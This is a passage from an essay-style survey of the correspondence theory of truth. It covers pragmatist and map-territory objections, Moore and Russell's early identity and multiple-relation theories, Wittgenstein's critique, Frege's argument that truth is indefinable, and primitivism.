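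The poster also makes the stronger claim that it is a "category error" to think correspondence holds between models and the world. Another commenter replied that if a theory matches what we see, and what we see matches the world, then the theory matches the world too, at least roughly. What we see can match the world even if we don't know that it does. Someone else asked who "we" are, since the poster has no direct access to other people's minds and so, by the same reasoning, should talk only about models of other people. Few people who find the poster's argument persuasive would accept that conclusion.

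One way to connect models with the world is through causes, since the sun helps cause our beliefs about it. The poster objects that the sun also helped cause Ptolemy's mistaken beliefs about how it moves, and that a cause cannot be correct or incorrect. A commenter replies with Jerry Fodor's idea that if cows sometimes cause people to say "horse", they do so only because horses cause people to say it, and this dependence marks the cow cases as mistakes.

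### Truth as predicted experience

Gordon Worley's post *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* raises a different objection. Worley argues that if we define truth as a match between our map and the territory, we have to assume the territory exists before we have any standard for judging whether that assumption is true. Worley prefers to assume only experience, and to call a belief true to the extent that it predicts what we experience.

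But the definition doesn't require the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that saying a thought is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact doesn't commit anyone to the existence of facts. Only someone who also claims that some thoughts are true is committed to that. Someone who doubts that there is a world outside experience can therefore accept the definition while doubting that any of our thoughts about such a world are true.

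Worley's own proposal also looks like a correspondence theory. A commenter noted that it treats experience as the relevant reality and prediction as the relation to it. Worley answered that if there is nothing but experience, we have only things corresponding to themselves. That doesn't seem right, because a prediction can fail, so it must be different from the experience it predicts.

On Worley's account, Sally's belief is false because she expects to see the marble in the basket and won't. But if she goes home and never looks, no experience will contradict her belief. We can say that she *would* have seen an empty basket if she had looked, but that is true because Anne moved the marble. A correct prediction can also rest on a false belief. Someone who thinks a stopped clock is working may happen to look at it when it shows the right time. Looking again an hour later would reveal the mistake,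 but perhaps nobody will.

The longest exchange under the post was about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and that change together, step by step, according to fixed rules. Since these rules allow patterns that work as computers, a large enough grid could contain thinking creatures. A complete description of an N-by-N grid has N² "on" or "off" entries for each step. No creature in the grid could write this down, but one might believe that such a description exists and follows the rules.

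A commenter asked Worley whether this creature would be right, and Worley said it would be, but only by coincidence. The commenter replied that if the creature's hypothesis kept making successful predictions, it would have good evidence and its success would be no coincidence. Worley then allowed that a creature could become almost certain of an objective world by treating it as a hypothesis, and objected only to assuming it at the start. This is a view about the order in which we should justify our beliefs, and a correspondence theorist can agree with it. The creature's belief is true because of how the cells are arranged, even if successful predictions are its only reason for holding it. Another commenter argued more generally that a definition of truth can be correct even if some of the creatures it covers cannot discover some truths.

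### Whether knowledge requires a comparison

Ingthorsson (2019), in *There's No Truth-Theory Like the Correspondence Theory*, separates the question of how our beliefs relate to their objects from the question of how we reason and talk about that relation. The comparison argument infers an answer to the second question from an answer to the first. According to this argument, if truth is correspondence, we can know things only by finding out that our beliefs correspond to reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two assumptions behind this inference, and both are doubtful.

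The first assumption is that we can know something only if we also know that it is true. On the usual accounts of knowledge, Anne knows that the marble is in the box if she believes it, she is justified in believing it, and it is true. She doesn't need a belief about her belief. A three-year-old who lacks the idea of a true thought can know where a marble is. If knowing something did require knowing that it is true, then knowing that it is true would require knowing that this second claim is true, and so on without end.

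The second assumption is that if truth is correspondence, we can know that a belief is true only by knowing that it corresponds. By the same reasoning, nobody could have known that there was water in the Nile before the discovery that water is H₂O. But people did know, because they could see it and drink it. Even a chemist can find out whether a glass contains water by tasting it. So Sally can find out that her belief was false without comparing it with a fact. She looks in the basket, sees that the marble isn't there, and applies the equivalence schema.

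Defenders of the comparison argument can reasonably reply that chemists can both examine a liquid's composition and taste it, so they can confirm that the taste of water is a reliable sign of H₂O. Sally can check her eyes with her hands, but she has no independent way to check whether all her ways of finding out about the world, taken together, are reliable. The analogy with water doesn't remove this difficulty, but it does show that Sally can know where her marble is without first solving it, unless we add the very strong requirement that nobody can learn anything from a source before proving that the source is reliable.

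Fennell thinks correspondence makes scepticism hard to avoid in another way. If even the best justification never guarantees truth, it is "a short step" to thinking that justification has nothing to do with truth. That step is a mistake, because justification can be evidence of truth without guaranteeing it, just as smoke can be evidence of fire.

Scepticism would count against correspondence in particular only if rival theories made truth easier to find. To check whether a belief coheres with all our others, we would have to know what the others are, and nobody could list them. Even with a list, a straightforward consistency check on beliefs built from a hundred simple sentences may have to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways for those sentences to be true or false together. Kant's argument also applies to coherence, since we can find out about our beliefs only by forming further beliefs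 about them.

Success is easier to observe in the short term. Sally knows at once that she hasn't found her marble. But nobody has observed James's "long run", and Peirce's final agreement is no easier to recognize. So the comparison argument gives us no reason to prefer these theories.

### A pragmatist case for correspondence

Pragmatists also object that if we can't see whether our thoughts correspond to reality, aiming at correspondence seems to make no practical difference. Kaspers (2023), in *The Practical Bearings of Truth as Correspondence*, argues that it does make a difference, and that pragmatists should by their own standards accept correspondence, at least for some subjects.

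The argument begins with the philosopher Huw Price's imaginary community, whose members assert only what they sincerely believe and have good evidence for, but don't aim at truth beyond that. Suppose two members disagree about where a marble is. Sally asserts that it is in the basket and Anne that it is in the box. If both are sincere and have good evidence, neither has broken a rule, so they have no more reason to argue than people who like different flavours of ice cream. By contrast, we treat such a disagreement as a sign that someone has made a mistake. This gives us a reason to argue and share our evidence, which generally leads us to more useful beliefs.

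Price thinks we have this aim whenever we assert something. Kaspers makes an exception for matters of taste. A belief about whether pistachio ice cream is nice is useful to you if it leads you to food you enjoy, and it wouldn't be more useful if everyone else shared it. In science, it is generally worthwhile to work towards beliefs that everyone can share, because a belief that is useful to one person will usually be useful to others too.

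Kaspers thinks it works better for scientists to assume that at least one side in a disagreement is mistaken, even if no evidence will ever show which, than to aim only at beliefs that would survive any amount of further investigation. On this assumption a theory can be true even if no possible evidence could show it, and Kaspers takes this to be a correspondence standard of truth. If scientists aimed only at beliefs that would survive investigation, two incompatible theories might both survive, and then neither scientist would have made a mistake. Nobody can tell when investigation is complete, so an overconfident scientist could also decide that it already is and ignore a rival theory without finding anything wrong with it, a point Kaspers made in 2022.

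A pragmatist might call correspondence a useful fiction. Kaspers replies that calling it a fiction means calling it false, and that a pragmatist who judges beliefs by their practical benefits has no grounds for calling a beneficial belief false. This reply works against pragmatists who equate truth with practical benefit, but anyone else can accept that believing in correspondence is useful and still ask whether truth is correspondence.

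Correspondence theories are also not the only ones that allow truth to go beyond the evidence. Deflationists can agree that the thought that the bucket on the distant planet holds nine rocks is true if and only if it holds nine rocks, whether or not anyone could ever count them. If one person says nine and another says ten, at most one of them is right. Kaspers objects that deflationists can't explain why we should aim at truth in science but not in matters of taste. But people want different things from science than from matters of taste, and that may explain the difference. Kaspers comes close to accepting this by allowing that truth may be correspondence in both cases and that the difference may lie only in how we use the notion.

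## Truth as correspondence to a fact: Moore and Russell, 1899 to 1913

Moore and Russell are famous for defending the correspondence theory, but both rejected it at first. Around 1900 they thought that a true proposition is itself a fact, so it doesn't have to correspond to one.

In *The Nature of Judgment* (1899), Moore argued that propositions consist of concepts, which he did not regard as mental. We can think of the concept red, but it would be the same if nobody did. Someone who says "This rose is red" connects red with the concepts that make up the rose, and says nothing about their own ideas. Moore concluded that the rose and everything else in the world consist of concepts too, a view he admitted must look paradoxical and even contemptible. This removed the distinction between a truth and the reality it is about. A few years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,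 he wrote that a truth is no different from the piece of reality that correspondence theorists wanted to match it with. If the marble is in the box, the true proposition that it is there is the same thing as the fact that it is there. Philosophers now call this the identity theory of truth.

Moore also objected to correspondence because 2 + 2 = 4 is true whether or not there are things to count. If truth always depended on how existing things are combined, its truth would depend on there being things to count. This objection works against theories that recognize only existing objects and their arrangements, but not against a theory that allows facts about numbers.

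Russell, whom Moore had converted, held that propositions contain ordinary things, so that the proposition that the marble is in the basket contains the actual marble, the actual basket and the relation of being in. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *A Brief History of Truth*, attribute this view to his belief that propositions would otherwise have to be made of ideas, which would be "a veil between us and outside things".

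### Why false propositions were a problem

A proposition must be more than a list of its parts, because a list can't be true or false. Russell's example was "A differs from B". If we just list A, difference and B, we leave out what makes them a proposition, which is that difference actually relates A to B. But Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and if the relation *being in* actually relates the marble to the basket, then the marble is in the basket. So it is hard to see how the proposition she believes could be a proposition at all without being true.

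In 1904, Russell still thought that false beliefs must have objects. Two people can believe the same false thing, so there seems to be something that they both believe. Asay describes a further argument in *Russell on Truth*. Suppose that the marble is in the box and the basket is empty. Russell inferred that the true belief "If the marble is in the box, the basket is empty" has an object too. That belief is equivalent to "If the basket is not empty, the marble is not in the box", so this second belief must also have an object. Russell thought that it could have one only if each of its halves did, and both halves are false. We could resist the argument by denying that a complex truth needs an object with a part matching each of its own parts, but Russell did not yet see how to do that.

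Russell therefore accepted that there are false propositions, or "fictions", alongside the facts. Both are combinations of real things, so he needed something else to distinguish them. He said that truth and falsehood are unanalysable properties, and that some propositions are true and others false much as some roses are red and others white. He saw at once that this makes our preference for true beliefs look like a taste for red roses. According to Candlish and Damnjanovic, he reassured himself that an ultimate ethical principle justifies the preference.

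Scholars disagree about whether to call this an identity theory. Asay argues that Russell never identified facts with true propositions, because he had not yet distinguished what someone believes from what makes the belief true. Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that identity couldn't have been the whole theory anyway, since false propositions are combinations of real things just as true ones are.

By the time of *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Russell had given up the view that a belief is a relation to a single object, a true or false proposition. There he asks what a person believes when they believe that Charles I died in his bed. It can't be the event of his dying in bed, because that never happened. It might be "that Charles I died in his bed", but this phrase seems incomplete until we add something like "I believe". If the phrase did stand for something, there would be falsehoods in the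 world that didn't depend on anyone's mind, which Russell found almost incredible. He thought it even worse that the difference between truth and falsehood would be unexplained, because we could say only that some of these objects are true and others false.

Russell rejected the view that true beliefs have a single object and false beliefs have none, because true and false beliefs would then differ in themselves, and we could tell whether a belief was true just by examining it. Sally's case supports him. Her state of mind is the same whether or not Anne has moved the marble, so it can't be a relation to one object when her belief is true and to nothing when it is false.

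Moore moved to correspondence at about the same time. In lectures from 1910–11, published in *Some Main Problems of Philosophy* (Moore 1953), he asked his audience to suppose that someone believes the audience is now hearing a brass band. They aren't, so the belief is false, and it would be true if they were. Moore noticed that this describes only the audience and the band, whereas calling the belief false ascribes to it a property that it shares with other false beliefs. He suggested that a belief is true when the fact to which it "refers" has being, and false when that fact has none.

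Moore then had to explain what "refers" means. We use the same words to name a belief and the fact that would make it true, as in the belief *that lions exist* and the fact *that lions exist*. The relation can't consist in sharing a name, since a belief can be true before anyone has named it. Moore thought the shared name must be a sign of some other relation, and that to find it we would have to work out what happens when somebody believes something. Russell was also trying to work this out.

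### Later identity theorists

The identity theory regained support towards the end of the twentieth century. Its defenders include Jennifer Hornsby and Julian Dodd, who published a book on it in 2000. The theory is appealing because when we think truly, what we think seems to be the very thing that is the case. For example, Anne thinks that the marble is in the box, and it is a fact that the marble is in the box.

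The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several answers from correspondence theorists. One is that the identity theory applies only to propositions. Anne's state of mind and the sentence "The marble is in the box" are not the marble's being in the box, so if they are true, it must be because of some relation to it. Another is that, on the identity theory, facts would have to be true, and it is strange to call the marble's being in the box "true". This second answer is weaker, because "proposition" and "fact" might be two names for one thing that we usually hear in different contexts, like "the evening star" and "the morning star".

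The last answer is that "that the marble is in the box" may be ambiguous. "The philosopher Socrates" and "the footballer Socrates" share a name but refer to different people. Similarly, "the proposition that the marble is in the box" and "the fact that the marble is in the box" may refer to different things. If so, the similar wording in Anne's case doesn't show that what she thinks is identical with the fact.

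The identity theorist also has to explain what Sally believes. If propositions contain marbles and baskets, the false proposition that the marble is in the basket would have been a fact if Anne had left the marble alone. It is therefore the same kind of thing as a fact, so the theory again needs Russell's fictions. Dodd avoids this by treating facts as true thoughts, meaning things people can think, rather than as pieces of the world. False thoughts are then no more puzzling than true ones. But calling Anne's thought a fact then only means that it is true, and a correspondence theorist can still ask how the thought is related to the marble.

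### Othello's belief

Russell's new idea was that no belief, true or false, has a single object. In *Truth and Falsehood* he uses the example of Othello, who wrongly believes that his wife Desdemona loves Cassio. If this belief were a relation between Othello and Desdemona's love for Cassio, there would have to be such a love, and Othello would be right.

Some relations need more than two terms. York is between London and Edinburgh, and if those two cities were the only places in the world, nothing could be between one place and another. Jealousy needs three people. Russell proposed that believing is a relation of this sort. When Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, believing relates four things:

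Believes (Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

This is one relation between all four, not three separate relations between Othello and each of the others. Othello could be aware of Desdemona, of loving and of Cassio without believing anything about them. Believing joins the four into what Russell calls a complex, in which loving is only one of the things joined, "a brick in the structure, not the cement". The belief is true if there is also a second complex, in which loving joins Desdemona to Cassio. This second complex is the fact that corresponds to the belief, and Othello isn't part of it. If there is no such complex, the belief is false.

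So Othello can be mistaken without there being a false proposition for him to believe. Desdemona, Cassio and loving are all real (within the play), and they would be the same if he were right. Plato had explained the falsehood of "Theaetetus flies" similarly, using a real man and a real activity. Russell's version also covers relations between several things and includes the believer. It meets his requirement that truth belong to beliefs but depend on something outside them, because Othello's belief is true only if Desdemona loves Cassio.

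In *Philosophical Essays*, Russell used the theory to explain why he thought perception can't be mistaken although judgment can. If you see a knife to the left of a book, you are related to a single complex, knife-to-left-of-book, and you couldn't be if there were no such complex. When you then judge that the knife is to the left of the book, you have the knife, the book and the relation before your mind separately. A judgment that only takes apart what you perceived must be true. But Russell admitted that we can't be quite certain, in any given case, that our judgment adds nothing to what we perceived. This limits how well the theory can answer those who say that we can never compare a thought with a fact, even if perception gives us the fact itself. Russell also had to attribute the errors in dreams and hallucinations to the judgments we base on them.

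The theory works best for beliefs about particular things and the relations between them. A child's belief that Father Christmas is on the roof seems to lack one of its objects, because Father Christmas doesn't exist. Russell could say that "Father Christmas" is short for a description, so the child believes there is someone who brings presents down chimneys and is on the roof. But this is a general belief, with no particular person among its objects. Candlish and Damnjanovic point out that Russell gave up the theory before trying to extend it to such beliefs.

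### The order of the terms

Othello's believing that Desdemona loves Cassio is different from his believing that Cassio loves Desdemona, though both involve the same four things: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. In 1910 Russell explained the difference by saying that loving has a direction, and that it comes before Othello's mind as going from Desdemona to Cassio. But in Othello's belief, loving is only one of the things related, and doesn't itself relate anyone to anyone. If it did go from Desdemona to Cassio, she would love him.

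In 1912 Russell held that believing puts its objects in an order, which avoids making Desdemona love Cassio whenever Othello believes she does. The belief is true if loving relates Desdemona and Cassio "in the same order as they have in the belief". But believing here has four places and loving has two, and Russell didn't explain why Desdemona's coming before Cassio in the belief matches her loving him rather than his loving her. The order of the words can't explain this because, as Russell noted, some languages show who loves whom by changing the endings of words. He could have added a rule to match up the places, but he would then have had to explain how Othello's believing includes that rule.

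Candlish and Damnjanovic raise a related difficulty about what holds the parts of a belief together. If loving relates Desdemona to Cassio inside the belief, then every such belief creates the fact that makes it true. If it doesn't, the belief lacks the connection that is in the fact, so it can't correspond to the fact and no belief is ever true. The second half of this argument seems hasty, because Russell didn't require the belief to resemble the fact in that way. He required only that the same objects also form a complex of their own. Candlish and Damnjanovic consider a reply like this, and answer that it still relies on a mysterious power of the mind to assemble and arrange real objects. That is a fair objection to Russell's account of belief, but not to his definition of truth.

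### Wittgenstein's objection

In 1913 Russell was writing a book on the theory of knowledge when his student Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked his theory of judgment. Scholars disagree about what the criticism was, but part of it was that the theory makes it possible to judge nonsense. Wittgenstein's example was judging that "this table penholders the book". If believing can relate Othello to any objects in any order, it can relate him to Desdemona, Cassio and Iago, none of whom is a relation, or to loving, Desdemona and Cassio in that order. He would then believe that Desdemona Cassios Iago, or that loving Desdemonas Cassio. These are not false beliefs, because nothing would count as either of them being right.

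Russell had said that one of the objects of a judgment must be a relation, and he could have added that it must go in the right place and relate things of suitable kinds. Wittgenstein thought no such addition should be needed. If Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, it should follow without any extra premise that either she loves him or she doesn't. With Russell's list of objects, this follows only if we add that the objects can fit together in that way. A single proposition would guarantee that they can, since it already puts them together, but Russell had introduced the theory to get rid of propositions.

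The objection made a deep impression on Russell, and he never finished the book. He later admitted that it was "unduly simple" to treat loving as just another object of Othello's belief. Some philosophers still thought he had been right to look for several objects. Ramsey (1927), for example, accepted Russell's 1910 reasons for denying that a judgment has a single object.

If Wittgenstein was right, Russell had not explained what it is to believe something. Truth could still be correspondence to a fact, since we can combine that definition with a different account of belief. But correspondence theorists would then need another way to explain false beliefs, and they have disagreed about how to do it.

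### Rival definitions of truth and falsehood

Without his theory of belief, Russell's definition is:

x is true if and only if x corresponds to some fact.

x is false if and only if x does not correspond to any fact.

This definition treats falsehood as the absence of a corresponding fact, so it doesn't need false facts. One problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it makes too many things false. A marble doesn't correspond to any fact, so it would be false. We can restrict the definition to truthbearers, but if a truthbearer is whatever can be true or false, the definition is circular. Russell could avoid this circularity because he had tried to explain what a belief is without mentioning truth. The definition also makes every truthbearer either true or false, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that "Pegasus flies" is neither.

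The main alternative brings in states of affairs:

x is true if and only if x corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains.

x is false if and only if x corresponds to a state of affairs that does not obtain.

Sally's false belief now corresponds to something, the marble's being in the basket. Marbles no longer count as false, since they don't correspond to any state of affairs, whether it obtains or not. The definition also helps with beliefs that involve "or". Suppose Sally believes that the marble is in the basket or in the box. Her belief is true, but the corresponding fact can't consist of two smaller facts, because it isn't a fact that the marble is in the basket. But a state of affairs can have one part that obtains and another that doesn't.

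This definition of truth requires reality to include states of affairs that don't obtain, which is very close to what Russell found incredible in 1910. He objected partly that there could be no falsehoods without minds to make mistakes. A defender can fairly reply that a state of affairs that doesn't obtain is like a property that nothing has, such as being a horse with wings, and is not a falsehood or a mistake. Many philosophers accept such properties. Russell also objected that the difference between truth and falsehood remains a mystery. This is harder to answer, because the definition explains truth by what obtains but doesn't explain obtaining. Alexius Meinong, whose view Russell was attacking, held that being factual is a fundamental property that nobody can define.

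A false belief can't correspond to a fact that doesn't exist, because if there is no such fact, the belief has nothing to refer to. This is the sophists' puzzle about thinking what is not. Moore came close to proposing such a correspondence when he said that the fact to which a false belief refers has no being. We can take him to mean only that no fact corresponds to the belief, which is Russell's definition of falsehood, or that the belief corresponds to something that doesn't obtain.

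A further definition uses two relations:

x is true if and only if x agrees with some fact.

x is false if and only if x disagrees with some fact.

Russell himself adopted a version of this view in 1918. It relates Sally's false belief to something real, because the belief disagrees with the fact that the marble is in the box. The view needs no states of affairs that fail to obtain, and it doesn't make the marble itself false, because a marble doesn't disagree with anything. But it has to explain disagreement as well as agreement, and disagreement can't just be a failure to agree. If it were, Anne's true belief that the marble is in the box would also be false, because it doesn't agree with the fact that Charles I died on the scaffold.

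Defining disagreement between a belief and a fact as the fact's ruling out the belief uses the notion of truth again, because a fact rules out a belief if the belief can't be true while the fact exists. The marble's being in the box rules out its being in the basket in this sense, much as Theaetetus' being at rest rules out his flying. There may also be no such fact about where the marble is. If Anne had burned the marble to ashes, Sally's belief would still be false, although the marble wouldn't be anywhere else. We could say that her belief disagrees with the fact that the marble is not in the basket, but that requires negative facts. Russell accepted negative facts in 1918, but many philosophers have found them no easier to believe in than false propositions.

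## Frege's argument that defining truth is circular

Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, argued that correspondence theories fail for a reason that also defeats every other definition of truth. He gave the argument in "Logic", an unfinished manuscript of 1897, and again in the 1918 essay "Der Gedanke" ("Thought"). It is only a few lines long, and philosophers still disagree about what its premises are.

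Frege first asks how closely a true idea would have to correspond to reality. If the correspondence were perfect, nothing would distinguish the idea from the reality, so they would be one thing and not two. But people who define truth as correspondence mean that an idea agrees with something other than itself. They could say that the two need to correspond only in a certain respect, as a map and a town do. Frege's reply runs:

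1. Suppose that a thought is true if it corresponds to reality in a certain respect.
2. Then to decide whether a thought is true, we have to decide whether it is true that the thought corresponds to reality in that respect.
3. But this is another question about whether something is true.
4. If we apply the definition again, we get another question of the same kind.
5. So the definition fails to explain truth.

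The argument applies to any definition of truth, not only to correspondence. A definition has to name some characteristics that true thoughts have, and we can always ask whether it is true that a given thought has them. If truth were coherence, for example, we would have to ask whether it is true that Sally's belief coheres with the right system. In 1918 Frege concluded that the word "true" is probably indefinable. He had been less cautious in an earlier manuscript, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, where he called truth "obviously something so primitive and simple" that we cannot reduce it to anything simpler.

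Kant's circle was about checking our thoughts, whereas Frege's conclusion is about defining truth. But Frege reaches it by asking how we would apply a definition, and his argument looks weakest at step 2. To apply the definition, we have to decide whether the thought corresponds to reality, not whether it is *true* that it does. As Heck and May point out in *The Birth of Semantics*, someone can surely wonder whether 5 is prime without raising any question about truth. They find the missing premise a few lines later in the manuscript, where Frege writes that predicating truth "is always included in predicating anything whatever". On this view, when Anne asserts that the marble is in the box, she thereby asserts that this is true. So for Frege, asking whether Sally's belief corresponds to reality is already asking a question about truth.

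### An endless series of judgments

Michael Dummett's well-known reading turns the argument into an infinite regress. According to Stepanians (2003), in *Why Frege Thought It to Be "Probable" That Truth Is Indefinable*, this reading relies on the premise that before we can judge that something has a property, we must decide whether it is true that it has that property. To find out whether a thought p is true, Sally has to establish C(p), the claim that p corresponds to reality. But before that she has to decide whether C(p) is true, which means establishing C(C(p)), and before that C(C(C(p))), and so on. She would have to complete this endless series before she could establish C(p).

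Dummett thought that the argument, read this way, fails. The premise would also stop Sally from judging that the marble is round, since she would first have to decide whether it is true that the marble is round. The premise makes all judgment impossible, whether or not anyone has tried to define truth, so the regress gives us no reason to think the definition is at fault.

If we drop the word "first", the series is still endless but harmless. When the marble is in the box, it is true that it is in the box, and true that this is true, and so on, but nobody has to work through the series to find the marble. *On Semantic and Ontic Truth* attributes this kind of reply to Dummett and Scott Soames, who note that we can pass immediately from "Sea water is salty" to "'Sea water is salty' is true".

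The series is also harmless when we consider what each truth depends on. On a correspondence theory, Anne's belief that the marble is in the box is true because it corresponds to the marble's being there. The thought that her belief corresponds is true because her belief does correspond. Each later truth depends on an earlier one, and the first depends on the marble's being in the box. The regress would be vicious only if each truth depended on the next, so that Anne's belief could not be true unless infinitely many other thoughts were.

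*On Semantic and Ontic Truth* treats the regress and the circle as the two horns of a dilemma. Either the questions go on forever, or we assume that we know what it is for the correspondence relation to hold. Anyone who defines truth therefore relies on an understanding of what it is for something to be the case. This is right, but someone who defines a square as a rectangle with equal sides relies on that understanding too. To understand what it is for it to be the case that the marble is in the box, we seem to need only to understand what it is for the marble to be in the box.

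### A definition that teaches us nothing

Stepanians doubts that Frege had a regress in mind. For Frege, wondering whether the marble is in the box and wondering whether it is true that the marble is in the box are the same mental act, which we can describe in endlessly many ways, so there is no series of acts to complete. Frege used the image of a man on a treadmill who keeps falling back to where he was because each step gives way.

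On Stepanians's reading, Frege objects that we can't learn anything from a definition of truth. By contrast, we could use the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to teach someone the concept of knowledge. To find out whether Anne knows that the marble is in the box, we can ask whether she believes it, whether she has good reason to, and whether it is true. Someone without the concept of knowledge could answer these questions. If truth consists in having some characteristic G, we find out whether Sally's belief is true by asking whether it is G. But if this is the same as asking whether it is *true* that the belief is G, someone without the concept of truth couldn't ask the question.

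This explains why Frege said only that truth is "probably" indefinable, since finding several definitions useless doesn't prove that no useful one exists. It also answers the objection that the argument proves too much. Even if every thought contains the concept of truth, including thoughts about knowledge, that would make a definition of truth circular but not a definition of knowledge.

But the argument now needs the premise that the concept of truth is part of every thought, and Stepanians suspects this premise is false. Bernard Bolzano, Russell and Edmund Husserl all held that "5 is prime" and "It is true that 5 is prime" express different thoughts, even though neither can be true without the other. One reason to agree, given by Heck and May, is that "The thought that 5 is prime is true" refers to a thought, while "5 is prime" refers only to a number. Stepanians also accepts Wolfgang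 Künne's objection that the argument works only against definitions that list characteristics, and that there may be other kinds.

### Frege's view of judgment

Kim (2021), in *Frege's Choice*, goes back to the regress but gives it a better starting point. Frege held that to judge is to grasp a thought and acknowledge its truth. Kim argues that this view leads to trouble if truth is a property of thoughts:

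1. To judge that the marble is in the box is to acknowledge the truth of the thought that it is in the box.
2. If truth is a property, to acknowledge the truth of a thought is to ascribe that property to the thought.
3. To ascribe a property to something is to judge that it has the property.
4. So if truth is a property, to judge that the marble is in the box is to judge that the thought that it is in the box is true.

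By the same reasoning, that judgment consists in judging that a further thought is true, and so on. Here the regress is vicious, because we never reach an account of what judging consists in. We can't escape it by saying that all these judgments have the same content. If "true" stands for a property, the judgment in step 4 is about a thought, whereas the original judgment was about a marble. Frege did think that adding "it is true that" leaves a thought unchanged, but on Kim's reading he also held that the addition would change the thought if "true" stood for a property, and he concluded that it doesn't stand for one.

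Neither correspondence nor definition appears in the steps, so they would work equally well against someone who thinks that truth is a simple property that nobody can define. If the steps are sound, we must give up either Frege's view of judgment or the ordinary view that truth is a property. Frege gave up the ordinary view. Sluga's *Frege on Truth and the Imperfection of Language* contrasts his conclusion that truth is not a quality at all with that of Moore, who argued in a similar way that nobody can define "good" but concluded that goodness is a special kind of quality.

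Frege replaced the property of truth with an object, which he called the True. He thought that every true sentence refers to this object, as a name refers to a person, and that judging is advancing from a thought to the object its sentence refers to. Kim takes this to mean that when we judge, we identify what the sentence refers to with the True. The regress starts again if identifying two things means judging that they are identical, but Kim replies that we can identify things without making that judgment. For example, someone who mishears Jane's name as "Jean" and later says "Jean is a virtue ethicist" has treated Jane as the person called "Jean" without judging that Jane is Jean.

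An obvious response is that we might also ascribe truth to a thought without making a further judgment, in which case truth could be a property after all. Kim answers that ascribing a property to something, in the sense that commits us to its having the property, seems to be the same as judging that it has it. Kim may be right, but the conclusion that truth is not a property then rests on a small difference.

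It is easier to reject Frege's view of judgment. Peter Hanks, for example, thinks the basic act is ascribing a property to a thing. When Anne judges that the marble is in the box, she ascribes a location to the marble and doesn't also need to do anything to a thought. Heck and May keep more of Frege's view, but deny that judging is ascribing truth. An actor who says on stage "The thought that 5 is prime is true" uses the word "true" but asserts nothing. Heck and May think true thoughts do share a property, since they all refer to the True, but that this property is not what is fundamental about truth.

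Another difficulty is that Frege's premise, that judging involves acknowledging truth, is either implausible or too weak to show that the definition is circular. If acknowledging truth requires the concept of truth, then three-year-olds who don't yet understand that a belief can be false presumably can't judge where a marble is, which is hard to believe. If it doesn't, then we can judge that a belief corresponds to reality without using the concept of truth, and the definition doesn't presuppose what it defines. Similarly, a definition of "sentence" has to be a sentence, but it isn't circular, because people can use sentences without having the concept of a sentence.

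### "Or", "not" and the theory applied to itself

A different charge of circularity concerns logical words. Some modern correspondence theories, like Ockham's account, explain the truth of complex sentences clause by clause:

"Not-p" is true if and only if "p" is false.

"p or q" is true if and only if "p" is true or "q" is true.

The second clause uses "or" to say when a sentence containing "or" is true. This is fine if we already understand "or". But logic textbooks often use such clauses to explain what "or" means, and explaining "or" in terms of truth and truth in terms of "or" is circular. Shorter definitions can have the same problem. For example, Russell's definition of falsehood as *not* corresponding to any fact uses "not".

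A correspondence theorist can avoid the circle by explaining "or" through its role in reasoning. From "The marble is in the box" we may infer "The marble is in the box or in the basket", and whatever follows from each half of an "or" sentence also follows from the whole. We can state these rules without mentioning truth. The natural reason to use them rather than others is that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, but a child can learn to follow them without knowing this.

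The charge also affects other theories, because it is hard to define anything without logical words. Even the equivalence schema contains "if and only if". Still, the charge shows that nobody can use the same clauses both to define truth and to teach the meaning of "or" to someone who doesn't know it.

Critics can also apply the theory to itself. If it is true that truth is correspondence to a fact, then this claim must itself correspond to a fact, and we seem to be using the theory to explain its own truth. But a theory can apply to itself without being one of its own premises, just as a dictionary can define "dictionary". It would be worse for the theory if it didn't apply to itself, because then at least one truth wouldn't consist in correspondence. Applying to itself is no evidence for the theory, though, since a false theory might do so as well.

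Applying the correspondence theory to thoughts about correspondence may require infinitely many facts. If Anne's belief corresponds to a fact, then the thought that it corresponds is also true and may need a fact of its own, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that few correspondence theorists claim that different truths always correspond to different facts, so most can let several truths correspond to one fact. The marble's position alone can't make it true that Anne's belief corresponds, because that also depends on what she believes. But her belief and the marble's position together seem to be enough for the later truths in the series.

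### Truth as a basic concept

Some philosophers think Frege was right that truth is indefinable, a view called primitivism, even if his argument is flawed. Asay (2013), in *Tarski and Primitivism About Truth*, notes that Moore and Russell soon abandoned primitivism for the correspondence theory, that Frege held it until he died, and that it then received little attention except from Donald Davidson.

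In *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, Davidson (1996) observes that philosophers puzzled by one basic concept regularly rely on others that are just as puzzling. The habit goes back to Plato, who tried to define knowledge as true belief plus something more, and worried about the something more while taking truth and belief for granted. Davidson thinks that truth, belief, cause and action are among the most elementary concepts we have, so we shouldn't expect to find simpler ones to define them with. We can still learn about truth by relating it to the others. For example, we explain why Sally goes to the basket by what she wants and believes, and why she fails by the fact that her belief is false.

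Asay (2021), in *Primitivism about Truth*, adds an argument based on how concepts depend on each other. The concept of a bachelor depends on the concept of being unmarried, which depends on the concept of marriage, and so on. If such chains can't be circular or endless, they must end in concepts that depend on no others. Asay argues that truth is a good candidate for such a concept because it applies to every subject and is connected to knowledge, assertion, meaning and much else.

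This shows at most that some concepts are basic. A concept can apply to every subject without being simple, and perhaps we should define it by its connections with other concepts. Asay's main argument is therefore a version of Frege's, without the claims about how we decide what is true. If the concept of truth is part of the structure of every thought, then every definition of it is circular. But the argument relies on the premise that caused trouble for Frege. Three-year-olds seem to be counterexamples to that premise, unless they have a form of the concept of truth that they can't yet apply to other people's beliefs.

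Asay claims that the *concept* of truth is basic, not the property. If the property were basic, "Some penguins live in Australia" would be true because it had this property, and not because of any penguins. We could not explain why some sentences have the property and others lack it, which was the trouble with Russell's comparison of true propositions to red roses. Asay names Colin McGinn and Trenton Merricks as recent philosophers who treat the property as basic, and thinks they have not carefully distinguished it from the concept.

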